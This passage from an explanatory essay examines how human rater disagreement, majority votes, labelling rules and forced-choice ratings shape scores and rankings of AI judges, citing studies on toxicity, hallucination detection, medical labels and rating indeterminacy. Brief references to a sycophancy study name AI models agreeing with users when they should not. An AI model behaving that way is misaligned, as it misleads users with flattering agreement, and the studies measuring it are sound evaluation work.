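New workers then rated the same items with context. They saw each word in a sentence and each comment alongside the one it replied to. On the most ambiguous tenth of the items, the ranges became 21.4% narrower for words and 25.7% narrower for comments. But across all items, disagreement rose by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments, which may be due to chance. Knowing what a comment replied to can make a worker more certain of a rating that other workers reject.

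Chen and Zhang also had small groups discuss their disagreements and write guidelines. A different set of workers then voted using the guidelines, and disagreement on the most disputed tenth of the items fell by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. Some of this fall may be a statistical artifact, because extreme scores usually shrink on a second measurement and a tenth of the items is only five. However, context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same items, so the guidelines probably caused some of the fall. They had no clear effect across all items.

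Disagreement may fall after discussion because people noticed a fact they had missed, or because they adopted a convention. For example, one group decided by convention that opposites such as "light" and "dark" count as similar. The group was choosing one meaning of "similar", and another group could have chosen the other.

Richer evidence doesn't reliably reduce disagreement either. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five people judge whether a statement followed from a photo caption, contradicted it, or did neither. The same five later judged the statement against the photo itself. Disagreement fell on 63 of the 225 items and rose on 85, with no clear change overall. Raters were fairly confident even on items they disagreed on, with average confidence between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 6. The researchers had picked items that an earlier dataset labelled "neither",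 and it's easier to agree that a caption leaves something open than to agree on what a photo shows.

### Raters judge their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates mistakes from defensible differences more directly. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, using the same three options as for the captions, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

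On reflection, the annotators still accepted 88.6% of their reasons. Agreement on the labels, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed labels that annotators had changed their minds about, so some of the apparent variety was error. But the items still had 1.5 different labels on average, each with a reason that its annotator still accepted.

Removing the reasons that most colleagues rejected raised alpha to 0.69, partly because deleting unpopular answers automatically increases agreement. Majority approval also doesn't show that a reason is sound. For example, one text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator thought this contradicted the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5, then withdrew the label, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the three colleagues still accepted the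 label.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgements to see whether they fitted one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator. They reasoned that if there were one truth, most of the variance should come from differences in item difficulty. They estimated a variance of 0.94 for items, 1.16 for how readily a judge accepted reasons, and 0.23 for particular pairs of author and judge. They concluded that a separate truth for each annotator fitted better.

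The evidence for that is weak. Four people can accept reasons at very different rates and still share a standard, if some are more lenient. The variance between pairs is more relevant, but it's the smallest of the three figures, and in four of the 16 pairs, someone is judging their own reasons. Chew and colleagues themselves warn that two annotators may agree with each other because they use the same faulty shortcut.

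### Is there one answer key?

Cultural consensus theory offers a more formal test. The anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for cases in which a researcher has a group's answers but no answer key. It assumes that one key exists, that all the questions are equally hard, and that people answer independently. Rater i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two raters then give the same answer with probability

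mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

because they match for certain if both know the answer and match by luck otherwise. Correcting for luck gives

m*ᵢⱼ = (L × mᵢⱼ − 1) / (L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ

If there is a single answer key, two raters with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 should match on 74% of two-option items. Correcting for chance matches gives 0.48, the product of their competences. One number per rater therefore accounts for the whole table of corrected matches.

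To test this, researchers run a factor analysis on the table. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern it explains. If the raters share one key, the first eigenvalue should be large and the others close to zero. By the usual rule of thumb, the first should be at least three times the second, and no rater should have negative competence. Romney, Weller and Batchelder found that a group of Guatemalan women shared a key for which illnesses are contagious, but not for which ones need "hot" or "cold" remedies.

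A simple version of the test needs only four raters. If all four raters share one answer key, D₁D₂ × D₃D₄ must equal D₁D₃ × D₂D₄, so multiplying the agreement within two pairs should give the same result however the four are paired. Kappa roughly approximates the corrected match. In Mao's study, pairing the two humans with each other and the two recent AI judges with each other gives 0.17 × 0.60 = 0.10, while pairing each human with an AI judge gives 0.02 × 0.21 = 0.004. Kappas from 90 items are imprecise, but closing that gap would take several large errors in the right directions. The AI judges seem to share something with each other that they don't share with the humans.

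A panel with two answer keys can easily pass the rule of thumb. Suppose six raters, each with a competence of 0.8, are split evenly between two schools whose keys differ on a quarter of the two-option items. The corrected match is 0.64 within a school and 0.32 between schools, so the eigenvalues are 3 × (0.64 + 0.32) = 2.88 and 3 × (0.64 − 0.32) = 0.96. Their ratio is exactly three, so the panel passes. A researcher who checked only the ratio would miss the split, which is visible in the second factor because the two schools fall on opposite sides of it.

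The formula's assumptions can also fail. Raters who tend to press "helpful" when unsure will match more often than the formula allows for, and real items differ in difficulty. Statistical models of rater error relax some of these assumptions, but a shared bias can still distort their results. If every rater always chose the longer answer, the test would yield one key and perfect competence. The Guatemalan women's key for contagion could likewise have been medically wrong without affecting the result. A researcher can test whether raters share a standard, but their agreement can't show that the standard is correct.

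That requires information from outside the ratings. Mao got some by giving an AI judge each astronomy question with the papers retrieved for a different question, so that the right label was almost always "not addressed". The share of questions the judge labelled as addressed by later research fell from 74% to 20%, so its labels depended on the evidence, but it still labelled too many questions as addressed. A benchmark organiser could similarly put a wrong date in one of the boiler emails. That would show which raters notice the error, but not how to weigh firmness against friendliness.

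## How do majority votes and labelling rules shape benchmark scores?

The case for majority voting goes back to the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose one of the two boiler emails really is better, and each of five raters has a 70% chance of recognising it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

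A majority vote among five raters is correct when at least three of them are correct. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 11 such raters, the majority is right 92% of the time. The figure approaches 100% as the panel grows, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

The theorem requires each rater to be right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

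Independence is also hard to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a polished answer hides an error. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of five is right 79% of the time, and a majority of a thousand only about 80%, because the larger panel gets nearly all the misleading items wrong.

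The encyclopedia's entry adds that the decision must be "correctness-apt", meaning it can be correct or incorrect. A jury's verdict meets this condition, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't. If the raters of the boiler emails are weighing firmness against friendliness, their vote may not meet it.

### Voting without a correct answer

Suppose that 60% of all potential raters prefer the firm email, 40% prefer the friendly one, and nobody is mistaken. A panel of three, drawn at random, returns the more popular view with probability

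0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Two such panels produce the same label with probability 0.648² + 0.352², or about 54%. Two individual raters would agree 52% of the time, so tripling the number of raters barely makes the label more stable. A panel needs about 41 raters for its majority to match the popular view 90% of the time. With an even number of raters, such as MultiPref's four, about a third of these items would end in a tie, and the organisers would need a rule for breaking it.

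A very large panel would settle the label, but 40% of the population would still disagree with it.

If an AI judge always picks the more popular answer on items like this one, it agrees with a random individual 60% of the time, with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, with that of five people 68%, and with that of 41 people about 90%. Using more voters raises the judge's reported accuracy by about 30 percentage points, even though the judge hasn't changed and just as many people disagree with it.

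### Why cleaner labels raise scores

This effect also appears in real data, but it is smaller. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three PhD students and 13 language models followed the same written instructions to answer one yes-or-no question about every text in a study, such as whether it was about taxes. The human coders didn't discuss difficult cases. On average, the models' agreement with the coders' majority label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 higher than their agreement with individual coders.

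Pooling the models' votes instead raised agreement with individual coders by 0.07. Pooling either human or model votes removes individual variation, so agreement can rise even if human majorities aren't especially good at finding the truth. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a majority label may override a minority reading that is just as defensible.

Nakamura and colleagues also held out one coder at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with more reliable coding, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. Five political scientists with relevant expertise also labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on those where the models were most divided. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the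 disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and instructions. But some of the texts may have a correct answer that is hard to find.

AI judges also do better when the human raters agree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes the UPHELD dataset, for which professional scriptwriters wrote conversations and language models replaced individual turns. Five annotators compared each replacement with the original for content and style, and said whether it was a reasonable continuation. The researchers then measured how often AI judges matched the annotators' most common label.

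| Annotators who gave the winning label | Match with a yes-or-no AI judge | Match with an AI judge using a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% | 34% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 | 93% | 63% |

The annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of the data. If that proportion holds for the items in the table, the yes-or-no judge's overall score is between 80% and 83%. An organiser who kept only the unanimous items could report 93% for the same judge.

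Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, with some justification. The annotators agreed most about random replies and rewordings of the original, both of which the researchers had included as checks. These should also be easy for an AI judge.

But dropping contested items can raise a score even when every item is equally easy for the judge. In a hypothetical benchmark, 95% of people prefer one answer on half the items, and 60% do on the other half. Three random raters label each item, and an AI judge always picks the more popular answer.

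| Labels | AI judge's score |
|---|---|
| Every individual vote | 77.5% |
| Majority of three | 82% |
| Majority of three, unanimous items only | 94% |

The panels are unanimous on 86% of the clear items but only 28% of the contested ones, so keeping only unanimous items cuts the contested share of the benchmark from half to a quarter. On the contested items that remain, the panels side with the popular answer 77% of the time, up from 65%, because they rarely vote unanimously for the less popular one. Most of the items removed are contested, and the judge scores lower on those than on clear ones. A quarter of the remaining items still divide the population 60 to 40, even though their panels were unanimous.

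It is reasonable to drop broken items, such as a prompt with a missing page. It is also fine to report a score for only the agreed items, as long as it is labelled that way. But people will also use the judge on contested cases, and the 94% doesn't apply to those.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest keeping the ambiguous items and reporting a range. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are clearly helpful, 20 are clearly unhelpful and 30 are contested. Its score ranges from 50%, if the contested answers all count as unhelpful, to 80%, if they all count as helpful. A second model has 55 clearly helpful answers, 35 clearly unhelpful ones and 10 contested ones, so its range is 55% to 65%. The first model leads by 71% to 61% if the organisers drop the contested answers, but trails by 50% to 55% if they count them all as unhelpful.

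To save work, the researchers propose flagging texts as ambiguous when several language models disagree about them, then having people check a random sample to correct the estimate. When a benchmark has many contested items, the range may be too wide to be useful.

### The disagreement deconvolution

The problem predates current AI judges. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked why software that detects toxic comments did well in tests but badly with users. On a popular dataset, the reported ROC AUC was as high as 0.95. This is the chance that the software rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the tests counted a comment as toxic if its combined label was "toxic", even though people disagree a lot about toxicity.

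Gordon and colleagues therefore compared the software's decisions with the views of individual annotators. Raw votes would be too harsh a test because some dissenting votes are slips, so they first estimated each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times. In many datasets, annotators answer some questions twice as a check for inattention, and the repeats show how often people depart from their usual answer. For datasets without repeats, the researchers approximated that rate from the overall pattern of votes.

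A simplified version shows how the correction works. If every annotator slips with probability f, and a share q of the votes are for "toxic", the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is

s = (q − f) / (1 − 2f)

Correcting for a slip rate of 10% makes a 90–10 vote unanimous, because slips can explain all the dissent. The same correction changes a 60–40 vote only to 62.5–37.5, so nearly all of that disagreement remains.

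After the correction, even a classifier that reproduced every combined toxicity label would have an ROC AUC of only 0.73. A better classifier of the same kind can't remove the remaining errors, because they come from people disagreeing with the label. The correction made little difference on classic tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, so Gordon and colleagues think majority labels are appropriate for those tasks.

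They insisted on a single decision per comment because a website must either remove a comment or leave it up. A soft label would record how people voted, but the website would still have to decide.

In the invented benchmark above, no judge that gives one answer per item can expect to agree with more than 77.5% of individual votes, and the AI judge has reached that ceiling. The ceiling is usually higher than the agreement between two people. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had two options and divided the experts in the same proportions, the split would be about 82 to 18, and a grader that always chose the more popular option would agree with individual experts about 82% of the time. The AI grader's 66% would be well short of that ceiling, although it is only five percentage points below the human figure.

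### Two rules for labelling a hallucination

Labels can also change because the question behind them changes. AI researchers say that a model hallucinates when it states something made up or false. To test software that detects this, they need answers with labels, and they often produce the labels automatically by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that this can mean either of two rules:

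- An answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support.
- An answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference answer is "Canberra", and a model answers "Canberra, which was founded in 1913". The date is correct but isn't in the reference, so the answer counts as a hallucination under the first rule but not the second.

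To measure how much this matters, the researchers collected 900 answers, one from each of three small models to each of 300 questions. One person labelled them all for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them independently, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven AI judges then labelled the answers using prompts based on each rule. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with the errors counted against the human labels:

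| Rule in the prompt | Answers called hallucinations | False alarms | Missed hallucinations | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 86% | 381 | 4 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Factually correct | 48% | 76 | 47 | 0.62 to 0.78 |

The human annotator called 45% of the answers hallucinations. The kappas are ranges because the researchers calculated a separate kappa for the answers from each of the three models.

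The second prompt was also more detailed, but that doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, changing the amount of detail made no detectable difference, while changing the rule did. Removing the extra material from answers reduced the false-alarm rate under the first rule from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Stronger judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas of 0.69 to 0.74 even with the first prompt, apparently because it followed the instruction less literally. Switching between these two leading models could change what the benchmark's labels mean, even if the prompt stayed the same.

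Valjakka and colleagues don't claim that the second rule is always better. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may want to know about any claim that isn't in the contract, true or not. GPT-5.4 may have applied the first rule well, but there were no human labels for that rule to check it against. The kappa of 0.81 suggests that factual correctness, unlike overall helpfulness, has an answer for most items. But a score for detecting hallucinations means little unless the benchmark's organisers say which rule they used.

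Clearer instructions can also help human coders agree. In one of the political science studies, Nakamura and colleagues' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after they added better definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more, although two of the weaker ones did worse with the longer instructions. But the researchers note that coding every unclear text as "no" might also raise agreement while putting texts in the wrong category.

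### Where to cut a medical label

Medical datasets often ask several experts whether an image shows a particular sign of disease, then combine their answers into a single label, "present" or "absent". Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) observe in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive gets the same label as one that all 10 call positive.

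The cut-off for a positive label also affects which model scores best. Suppose one model flags images that at least half the experts would call positive, and another flags those that at least three in ten would. Under a majority rule, the first model gets a perfect score and the second raises false alarms. A screening programme might prefer a cut-off of three in ten because missed cases are harmful. The second model would then score perfectly, while the first would miss cases.

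Lionetti and colleagues tested four image-recognition models on nine tasks, three about skin lesions and six about chest X-rays. The usual label for the X-rays was the experts' majority vote. For the lesions, it depended on whether the experts' average rating exceeded a fixed value. Lionetti and colleagues scored the models against these labels and then against the experts' averaged ratings. Using the averaged ratings lowered the scores, narrowed the gaps between models, and changed which model came first on several tasks.

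In a further test of methods for finding faulty data, the top method stayed first, but the method that ranked second at finding wrong labels dropped almost to the bottom. The rankings were also more stable under the second method when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations.

The ranking covers only four fairly old models, and small score differences can easily reorder them, but the researchers found similar changes when they tried other models on one of the X-ray datasets. A split among doctors also means something different from a split over the boiler emails. A patient usually either has a collapsed lung or doesn't, so the doctors' split shows how uncertain they are about a fact that a better test might settle. But a better test isn't always available. The researchers cite a study of melanoma cases in which pathologists examining tissue, the usual gold standard, had an average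 kappa of only about 0.5.

### Separate scores for agreed and contested questions

Organisers can also keep contested material but score it separately. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all from around the 2024 state election in Saxony. Human annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was above 0.667, a conventional threshold for reliable labels, on whether a post was political and whether it was about Saxony. It was below the threshold on whether a post was intolerant, mainly entertaining, or meant to encourage reflection.

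For the two questions on which annotators agreed, the researchers compared six AI models' answers with the majority label. For the three contested questions, they ran each model five times and measured the squared gap between its share of "yes" answers and the annotators' share, so lower scores are better.

Qwen 2.5 VL 7B scored worst of the six models on overall accuracy for both agreed questions but best on intolerance, at 0.12 (lower is better). A version of Qwen about ten times larger was far better at recognising posts about Saxony but scored worse on intolerance, at 0.20. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model roughly matched the 27-billion-parameter one on the agreed questions and clearly beat it on intolerance (0.17 against 0.31) and entertainment (0.29 against 0.37).

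Ruiz and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't make a model sensitive to human disagreement. The results support that, but don't show that the smaller models understand disagreement better. When annotators split evenly, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 0.25, while one that answers at random scores close to zero over many runs. Qwen 7B also missed more of the political posts than any other model. It may just be less likely to answer "yes", which would help its intolerance score if most annotators found most posts tolerant.

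The researchers also split the benchmark by question rather than by post. Even on the questions where annotators generally agreed, they probably disagreed about a few posts, and the majority label still hides those disagreements.

### Settling disagreements in a meeting

When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, so they often discuss the case and agree on a label, a process called adjudication. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the effect of adjudication in a study of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the agents' conversations with customers, judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed company policy, and been right to change or not change the customer's records.

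The annotators disagreed most about policy compliance. They had the same policy document but agreed on only 65% of the conversations. They then met and decided that an agent complied if the final outcome did, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. When they independently judged the conversations again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. Both annotators now chose "compliant" more often, which made chance agreement more likely.

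Eighty of the 360 labels needed adjudication. Im used the final labels to compare four automatic ways of checking the agents, including an AI judge, and then repeated the comparison without the adjudicated labels. The main findings for correct handling and record changes held. For policy compliance, the ranking of the four methods changed, but the differences were within the margin of error, and Im drew no conclusion about which was best.

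This check can show whether a ranking depends on what two people decided in a meeting, but it can't show which method is better on the contested items, because it removes them. For policy compliance, the ranking matters little because all four methods did worse than a rule that called every conversation compliant. The methods matched the final labels between 60% and 67% of the time, while the rule would have matched 69%.

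### When a model writes the gold labels

Expert labels are expensive, so organisers sometimes have experts label a small sample and a model label the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality benchmark built this way. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code from 1 to 5 and resolved their differences by consensus. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39 directories. An AI judge's accuracy on those 39, which make up 72% of the benchmark, is therefore its agreement with another model.

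If the two models share a weakness, such as favoring tidy variable names, the benchmark will count it as accuracy. The 0.3 figure may also be optimistic, because it comes from the directories used to tune the model.

Even an error of that size matters for close comparisons. An early AI judge in the same project missed the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. An automated attempt to improve the judge's instructions accidentally deleted them, and the scoring software then recorded a 3 for every quality of every directory. The average error fell to 0.92, so the system accepted the change as an improvement. Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against having a model write the labels in this way, but says the alternative was no benchmark at all.

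## What happens when raters must pick one answer and several are defensible?

A vote can lose information before anyone combines it with other votes. One of the three people who chose A for the boiler emails may have thought B was just as defensible. The form offered only A and B, so that vote looks the same as one from a rater who thought B was plainly worse.

Guerdan and colleagues studied how this affects the checks that organisations run on AI judges. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" when more than one rating of an item is reasonable under the instructions. This can happen because context is missing, a word such as "toxic" is vague, or people disagree. A rater's "response set" contains every option the rater finds reasonable. Forced choice makes the rater pick one option from that set, and the pick may depend on habit as much as on the item.

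Researchers still routinely check AI judges against forced-choice labels. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people and an AI judge each decided, yes or no, whether an answer broke a given rule. The judge matched the people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71, close to the kappa between the people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reports that kappa on one of its categories was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans. It infers that much of the difficulty comes from the category, not the judge. That is plausible, but two raters with the same doubt can also pick opposite answers, and kappa doesn't distinguish this from a difference of opinion about the answer.

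### One comment and three groups of raters

Suppose the question is "Is this comment toxic?" Of all potential raters, 20% find only "yes" reasonable, 50% find only "no" reasonable, and 30% would accept either. These shares are the response-set distribution. If this last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the forced-choice distribution is 35% "yes" and 65% "no".

Guerdan and colleagues' model connects the two distributions with a matrix:

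O = F × θ

Here θ lists the shares of the response sets, O lists the shares of the votes, and each column of F gives the chances that a rater with a particular response set will choose each option. For this comment:

| Vote | Only "yes" reasonable (20%) | Only "no" reasonable (50%) | Both reasonable (30%) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 35% |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 65% |

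If we instead count everyone who finds each answer reasonable, the figures are 50% for "yes" and 80% for "no". They add up to 130% because the undecided raters count towards both.

An AI judge can have a response-set distribution too, if researchers ask the same model the same question many times. One judge might have response sets with exactly the same shares as the human ones, but always answer "yes" when both answers are reasonable. It would answer "yes" in 50% of runs and "no" in 50%, and would seem to disagree with people. A second judge might never treat both answers as reasonable, finding only "yes" reasonable in 35% of runs and only "no" in the other 65%.

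| | Chooses "yes" | Finds "yes" reasonable | Finds "no" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| First judge | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Second judge | 35% | 35% | 65% |

An organiser who compares votes will prefer the second judge, even though the first has the same response sets as the raters. Guerdan and colleagues use a similar pair to show that ranking judges by forced-choice agreement can produce a different order from ranking them by response sets.

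The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* observes that a model asked to choose the better of two equally good options will lean one way or the other. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (models' tendency to agree with users when they shouldn't), may offer an example. Three of the study's authors labelled 299 answers, and an AI judge matched their majority label on 275. In all 24 remaining cases, the judge found inappropriate agreement and the human majority didn't.

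That pattern would appear if the judge and the humans were uncertain about the same answers and the judge labeled those answers "yes". It would also appear if the judge used a stricter definition of inappropriate agreement. One forced-choice label per rater is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why more votes don't help

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings don't determine the response sets unless the task is fully specified, even if raters never make mistakes and organisers collect unlimited ratings. A task is fully specified if its options and instructions always leave each rater with exactly one appropriate answer, including when the rater is in doubt.

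With unlimited votes, an organiser would learn that the split on the toxic comment is exactly 35 to 65. But a quite different population would produce the same split. If 5% found only "yes" reasonable, 35% only "no", and 60% both, and that last group again split evenly, the votes would still be 35% "yes" and 65% "no", although 65% find "yes" reasonable and 95% find "no" reasonable.

This is because the three groups have two unknown shares (the third is the remainder), while the votes provide only one number. Even if an organiser knew that undecided raters split evenly, they could conclude only that between 35% and 70% of raters find "yes" reasonable. Without that knowledge, the upper limit is 100%, because every "no" voter might also have accepted "yes".

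Soft labels have the same problem. Recording "35% yes, 65% no" preserves more information than recording only "no", but the percentages still come from forced choices. Asking each rater the same question again doesn't solve the problem either. Gordon and colleagues' correction estimates the answer a person would give most often, but a rater who always resolves doubt to "no" will answer "no" every time, even while finding "yes" reasonable.

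### Picking a judge for a job

The loss matters most when someone uses the labels to choose an AI judge. Guerdan and colleagues consider two jobs for a judge. The first is content filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to block. The organisers set a threshold, τ, and block an output if at least that share of raters would find "toxic" a reasonable description. With τ at 40%, they block the comment above, because 50% of raters find "yes" reasonable. If they applied the same threshold to the votes, they would let the comment through, because only 35% of raters voted "yes". The second job is estimating prevalence, such as the share of a model's outputs that are toxic by the chosen threshold.

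A low threshold for removing content suits a children's website, while a high one suits a forum that wants to remove only what nearly everybody objects to. When raters must pick one answer, those who are undecided partly set this threshold without knowing it.

The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The tasks included judging whether online comments were toxic, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether news summaries were fluent, relevant and faithful to the article. The researchers drew 200 items for each task from existing datasets, and the models rated each item ten times. One version of the instructions told the model to select the one option that best applied, and the other told it to select all that could reasonably apply.

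For each measure of agreement with people, the researchers found the judge that scored highest. They then compared its performance on the two jobs with that of the judge that did them best.

The researchers describe how raters resolve doubt with a sensitivity parameter, β, which is the chance that someone who chose the negative option, such as "no", would also have found the positive one reasonable. In the example, 15 of the 65 percentage points of "no" votes come from undecided raters, so β is 15 / 65, or 0.23. The researchers could measure β for the AI judges because they had both kinds of rating from each model. On the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across the models, so forced choices can hide much more doubt in one model than in another. β also varied from task to task.

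Judges selected with the standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. On the toxicity task, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under the standard method. On the fluency task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated the share of summaries that were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a measure that compared vote distributions, but its estimate was 28 percentage points further off than Claude's.

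In the fluency comparison, the researchers set the human β to zero, so the humans' forced choices hid no doubt. The misranking came entirely from doubt hidden by the models' forced choices. Judges can therefore be misranked even when the human labels are clean.

The standard method didn't always fail. On one of the tasks about whether one sentence followed from another, the judge with the highest kappa was also the best at estimating prevalence. In a separate simulation with 50 artificial judges, the ordinary measures worked about as well as the response-set ones when people and judges tended to resolve doubt in the same direction, but badly when they tended to resolve it in opposite directions. An organiser can therefore get a good result from forced choice on a very subjective task, but only with some luck, because you can't tell from the votes how anyone resolves doubt.

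### Letting raters record doubt

The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If the toxicity form had offered "maybe: both answers are reasonable", the votes would have been 20% "yes", 50% "no" and 30% "maybe", and the response sets would have been visible. Without a definition, some raters will use "maybe" for a mildly toxic comment and others for a comment they don't understand.

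Organisers can also tell raters how to resolve doubt, for example with the instruction "If you could defend either answer, choose 'yes'." The raters would then split 50–50 on the comment, as the first judge did, and their apparent disagreement with that judge would vanish. This rule makes people and judges comparable, but organisers can no longer tell how many raters were undecided. It suits a filter that has to err on one side anyway, while a "maybe" option is better for an organiser who hasn't yet decided which side.

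Clear instructions can also save money. In the simulation, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

If the task can't be fully specified, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for the response set directly, with an instruction such as "Select all options that could reasonably apply." The organiser then compares the share of raters who ticked each option with the share of the judge's runs that included it. For a yes-or-no item, the measure they favour is

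(difference for "yes")² + (difference for "no")²

averaged over all the items. For the toxic comment, the first judge scores 0, and the second scores 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Across the range of assumptions in the experiments, this measure led to better choices of judge than any of the forced-choice measures.

When there are only two or three options, raters may find it easier to tick several than to choose one, because they don't have to settle close calls. With many options, they have to consider each one separately, which could take longer. Guerdan and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

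Many organisations already have thousands of forced-choice ratings and can't afford to start again. They can ask people to answer both versions of the question for about 100 items, and use the results to adjust the rest. Suppose 35 of 100 raters choose "yes", and 15 of those also tick "no" when allowed to. The other 65 choose "no", and 15 of them also tick "yes". So 43% of "yes" voters and 23% of "no" voters would have accepted the other answer. For an old item with 60% "yes" votes and 40% "no" votes, the estimates are

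"yes" reasonable: 0.60 + 0.23 × 0.40 ≈ 69%

"no" reasonable: 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.60 ≈ 66%

In the experiments, a small paired sample led to choices almost as good as those from complete response sets. But 100 pairs is still a small sample. An estimate of 23% from 65 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is probably precise enough to detect a strong lean, but not to distinguish two judges of similar quality.

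An organiser who can't collect even that much can try a range of values for β and see whether the same judge still ranks first. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this in the notes to their published code. Failing that, they advise comparing the whole distribution of votes instead of the majority labels. This can't recover the response sets, but it usually led to a better choice of judge than measures such as kappa did.

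### Simulated response sets and cautious raters

The biggest weakness of the experiments is that no human rater gave a response set. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed the human response sets by assuming a value for β. They repeated the analysis across the range of values found in the AI judges. The 31% figure therefore shows how bad the choice of judge could be if forced choices hide about as much uncertainty in people as in language models, though they may hide more or less.

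The researchers also used a single β for every item in a task. With β at 0.3, they counted a comment that all the raters called harmless as one that 30% of them could reasonably call toxic. Hidden doubt is probably common on borderline comments and rare on obvious ones. The paired-sample remedy relies on the same simplification, although an organiser with a larger sample could estimate β separately for close and lopsided votes.

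This assumption limits what the experiments can show. If v is the share of votes for "yes", the reconstructed share of raters who find "yes" reasonable is

v + β × (1 − v)

so two items with the same votes always get the same result. When β is 0.3, a filter that blocks comments once half the raters find "toxic" reasonable is identical to one that blocks them at 29% of the votes. On the human side, then, much of the experiment amounts to moving the cut-off, as Lionetti and colleagues did with medical labels. The strongest argument for asking about response sets is that two items with the same votes may differ in how much doubt they hide, and it would take real response sets to test how often that happens.

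The comparison also favours response sets by design, because the researchers defined good performance at both jobs in terms of them. That definition suits a filter whose owner wants to know whether a complaint would be reasonable. It makes less sense if the goal is to predict which of two emails a tenant will send. The tenant can send only one, so the forced choice is the outcome to predict, and a judge that resolves doubt differently from tenants is worse at predicting it.

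The researchers chose the comments behind the toxicity result because raters had disagreed about them, so the standard method might do better on an ordinary sample. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle uncertain cases differently, though neither limitation affects the theorem.

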